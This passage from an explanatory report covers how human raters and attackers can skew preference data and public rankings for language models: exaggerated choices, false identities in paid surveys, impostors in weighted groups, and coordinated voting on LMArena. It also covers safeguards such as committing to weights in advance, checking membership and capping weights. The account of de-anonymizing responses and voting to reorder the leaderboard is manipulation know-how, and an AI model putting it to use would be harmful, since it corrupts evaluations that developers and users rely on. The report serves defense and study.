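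In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that under standard preference training, when choices are noisy in this way and each rater has a fixed weight, a rater always gains by exaggerating a bit more. Suppose 50 raters lean towards A and 50 towards B, and all of them pick their preferred response 60% of the time. A then wins half of the comparisons. If A's supporters start picking A every time, A wins (50 × 1 + 50 × 0.4)/100, or 70%. With the same training penalty as before (β = 0.1), the model would give A in nearly every answer. If B's supporters also start picking B every time, A's share of wins returns to 50%.

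Raters have no incentive to exaggerate once everyone always picks the side they prefer, because their choices no longer show how strong their preferences are. Each comparison then becomes a vote, and honesty is the best strategy. A developer can move towards this by asking raters for one considered answer to each comparison and not treating hesitation as a sign of weak preference. However, a majority's mild preference then beats a minority's strong one.

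The proof assumes that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that training prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. It also assumes that raters care how the model turns out. Raters paid per task may never learn which model their ratings trained, so deliberate exaggeration is more plausible among campaigners than among ordinary paid raters.

### False identities in paid surveys

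Paid raters may lie about who they are to qualify for a study or to protect their privacy. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Workers most often reported giving untruthful answers about age (52.0%), gender (41.5%) and education (32.2%), though these figures are not the share of all answers that are false. Most respondents (79.6%) said they would answer untruthfully if a question felt like it violated their privacy, and 17.1% said they would if they feared the answer might be used against them. Such lies blur the differences between groups without favoring any particular response.

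*Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) reports a case of people falsely claiming to belong to a small group. The researchers offered payment for a survey of people who use devices or other aids to communicate, and flagged anyone who selected an invented organization in one of the questions. They then asked the 82 remaining respondents for proof, such as a photograph of their device. Twenty-nine sent nothing or sent obvious fakes, including pictures of famous device users, which left 53. Some of the 29 may have been genuine but unwilling to send proof, so this doesn't establish a fraud rate of 35%.

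Even so, that many impostors could change a result considerably. If 80% of the 53 verified people and 40% of the other 29 preferred B, the unchecked survey would have shown 66% support for B.

Small groups are the most exposed to false claims of membership. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) counts 101,954 active workers in the United States on Prolific, the platform that supplied PRISM's raters. Suppose that in a panel of about that size, 100,000 people, 1% belong to a group and 1% of the others falsely claim to. The group would then appear to have 1,990 members, of whom 990 would be impostors. If half of the panel belonged to the group, the same rate of lying would mean that only about 1% of the people claiming membership were impostors. Oversampling a small group can therefore recruit large numbers of impostors unless the developer checks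 membership.

Weighting then amplifies the false answers. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 raters belonged to a group that made up 10% of the population. If one of the other 990 falsely claims to belong to it, that person gets an eleventh of the group's weight, ten times the influence they had before.

### Coordinated votes in public rankings

Public rankings attract people who care about the outcome. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that roughly a thousand votes could change the order of models on LMArena if the site had no defenses. The attacker works out which model wrote an anonymous response, which the researchers did with more than 95% accuracy, and then always votes for or against that model. They tested the attack on an offline copy of the site. The live site already had bot protection,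 limits on voting speed and checks for malicious users, and its developers were adding logins and further tests for bots.

Far fewer votes can change the ranking when the contest is close. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that removing 2 of 57,477 ratings was enough to change the top-ranked model in a set of Arena data. For MT-bench, which uses expert raters and 80 carefully written questions, it took removing 92 of 3,355. The researchers found the most influential ratings by searching existing data, which an attacker can't do with votes that haven't been cast. The result shows that the lead was narrow and isn't evidence of tampering.

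Fixed group weights can limit the effect of this kind of attack. A thousand fake accounts claiming to live in the West could take over the West's result, but the region would still have only 10% of the total weight under the proportional rule. Under the equal rule it would have a third, so capturing the smallest group would give an attacker more influence.

### Safeguards and their costs

Publishing the groups and weights before collection takes little effort and stops the developer from choosing them to suit the result. It also supports honest answers. The lotteries that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe are strategyproof only if the weights don't depend on what participants report. Worst-group objectives break this condition, and so does weighting votes by opinion groups computed from those same votes. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, enough participants could in principle have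 coordinated their votes to form their own cluster, which would have given them something close to a veto. Committing in advance prevents the developer from using a division that only becomes visible in the data, though the developer can use it in the next round of collection.

When categories come from an outside body, such as a census, neither the developer nor the organizations that speak for groups control the boundaries and headcounts. The developer still decides which categories to use and whether to merge them, so it should commit to those choices in advance too. Official categories still omit some groups and can change with politics.

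The most direct defense against impostors is to check that people belong to the group they claim. For *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, researchers held a five-minute video interview with everyone who signed up online. They checked each person's identity and demographics, and also checked the signing of those who had said they used American Sign Language. They kept none of the identity information and sent each person a unique survey link. Five-minute interviews with 150 people from each of 40 groups would take 500 hours.

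Checking whether raters belong to a group can intrude on their privacy. A short conversation can confirm that someone uses sign language, but proof of religion or sexual orientation may require documents or someone else to vouch for them. People with the most to fear from disclosure are likely to drop out first, which would skew the sample of the group that the check was meant to protect. A separate organization could do the checks and tell the developer only whether each person passed, but raters would then have to trust that organization.

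Capping each rater's weight limits how much influence an impostor can gain. With a cap of 5 in the earlier example, joining the small group would multiply a person's influence by about 5.5 instead of 10. But the cap also reduces the group's share of the weight, so its real members lose influence. It doesn't stop a person from gaining influence by using many accounts.

Publishing each group's size and result lets outsiders recalculate the total with other weights or with some groups merged. They can't test finer divisions without more detailed data, which could identify people. If all three raters in a group prefer the same response, anyone who knows who is in the group also knows how they answered. Hiding results for small groups prevents this but conceals the groups whose influence depends most on the weights. If results are published while collection is still open, organizers can see how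 many more supporters they need to take the lead, such as 21 if their response trails 510 to 490.

Affected people should also be able to contest the categories before collection begins, because they may notice a group the developer overlooked. Hearing objections takes time, and well-organized groups will use the process more. Under equal weights, every new category takes influence from the existing ones, so the developer has to check whether a group is requesting one to gain extra influence by being counted twice. Proportional weights remove that incentive, so the developer can grant most requests that the sample size allows. If the developer hears the objections itself, it can still dismiss the inconvenient ones. An independent panel would offer more protection, but only if the developer agrees beforehand to accept its decisions.
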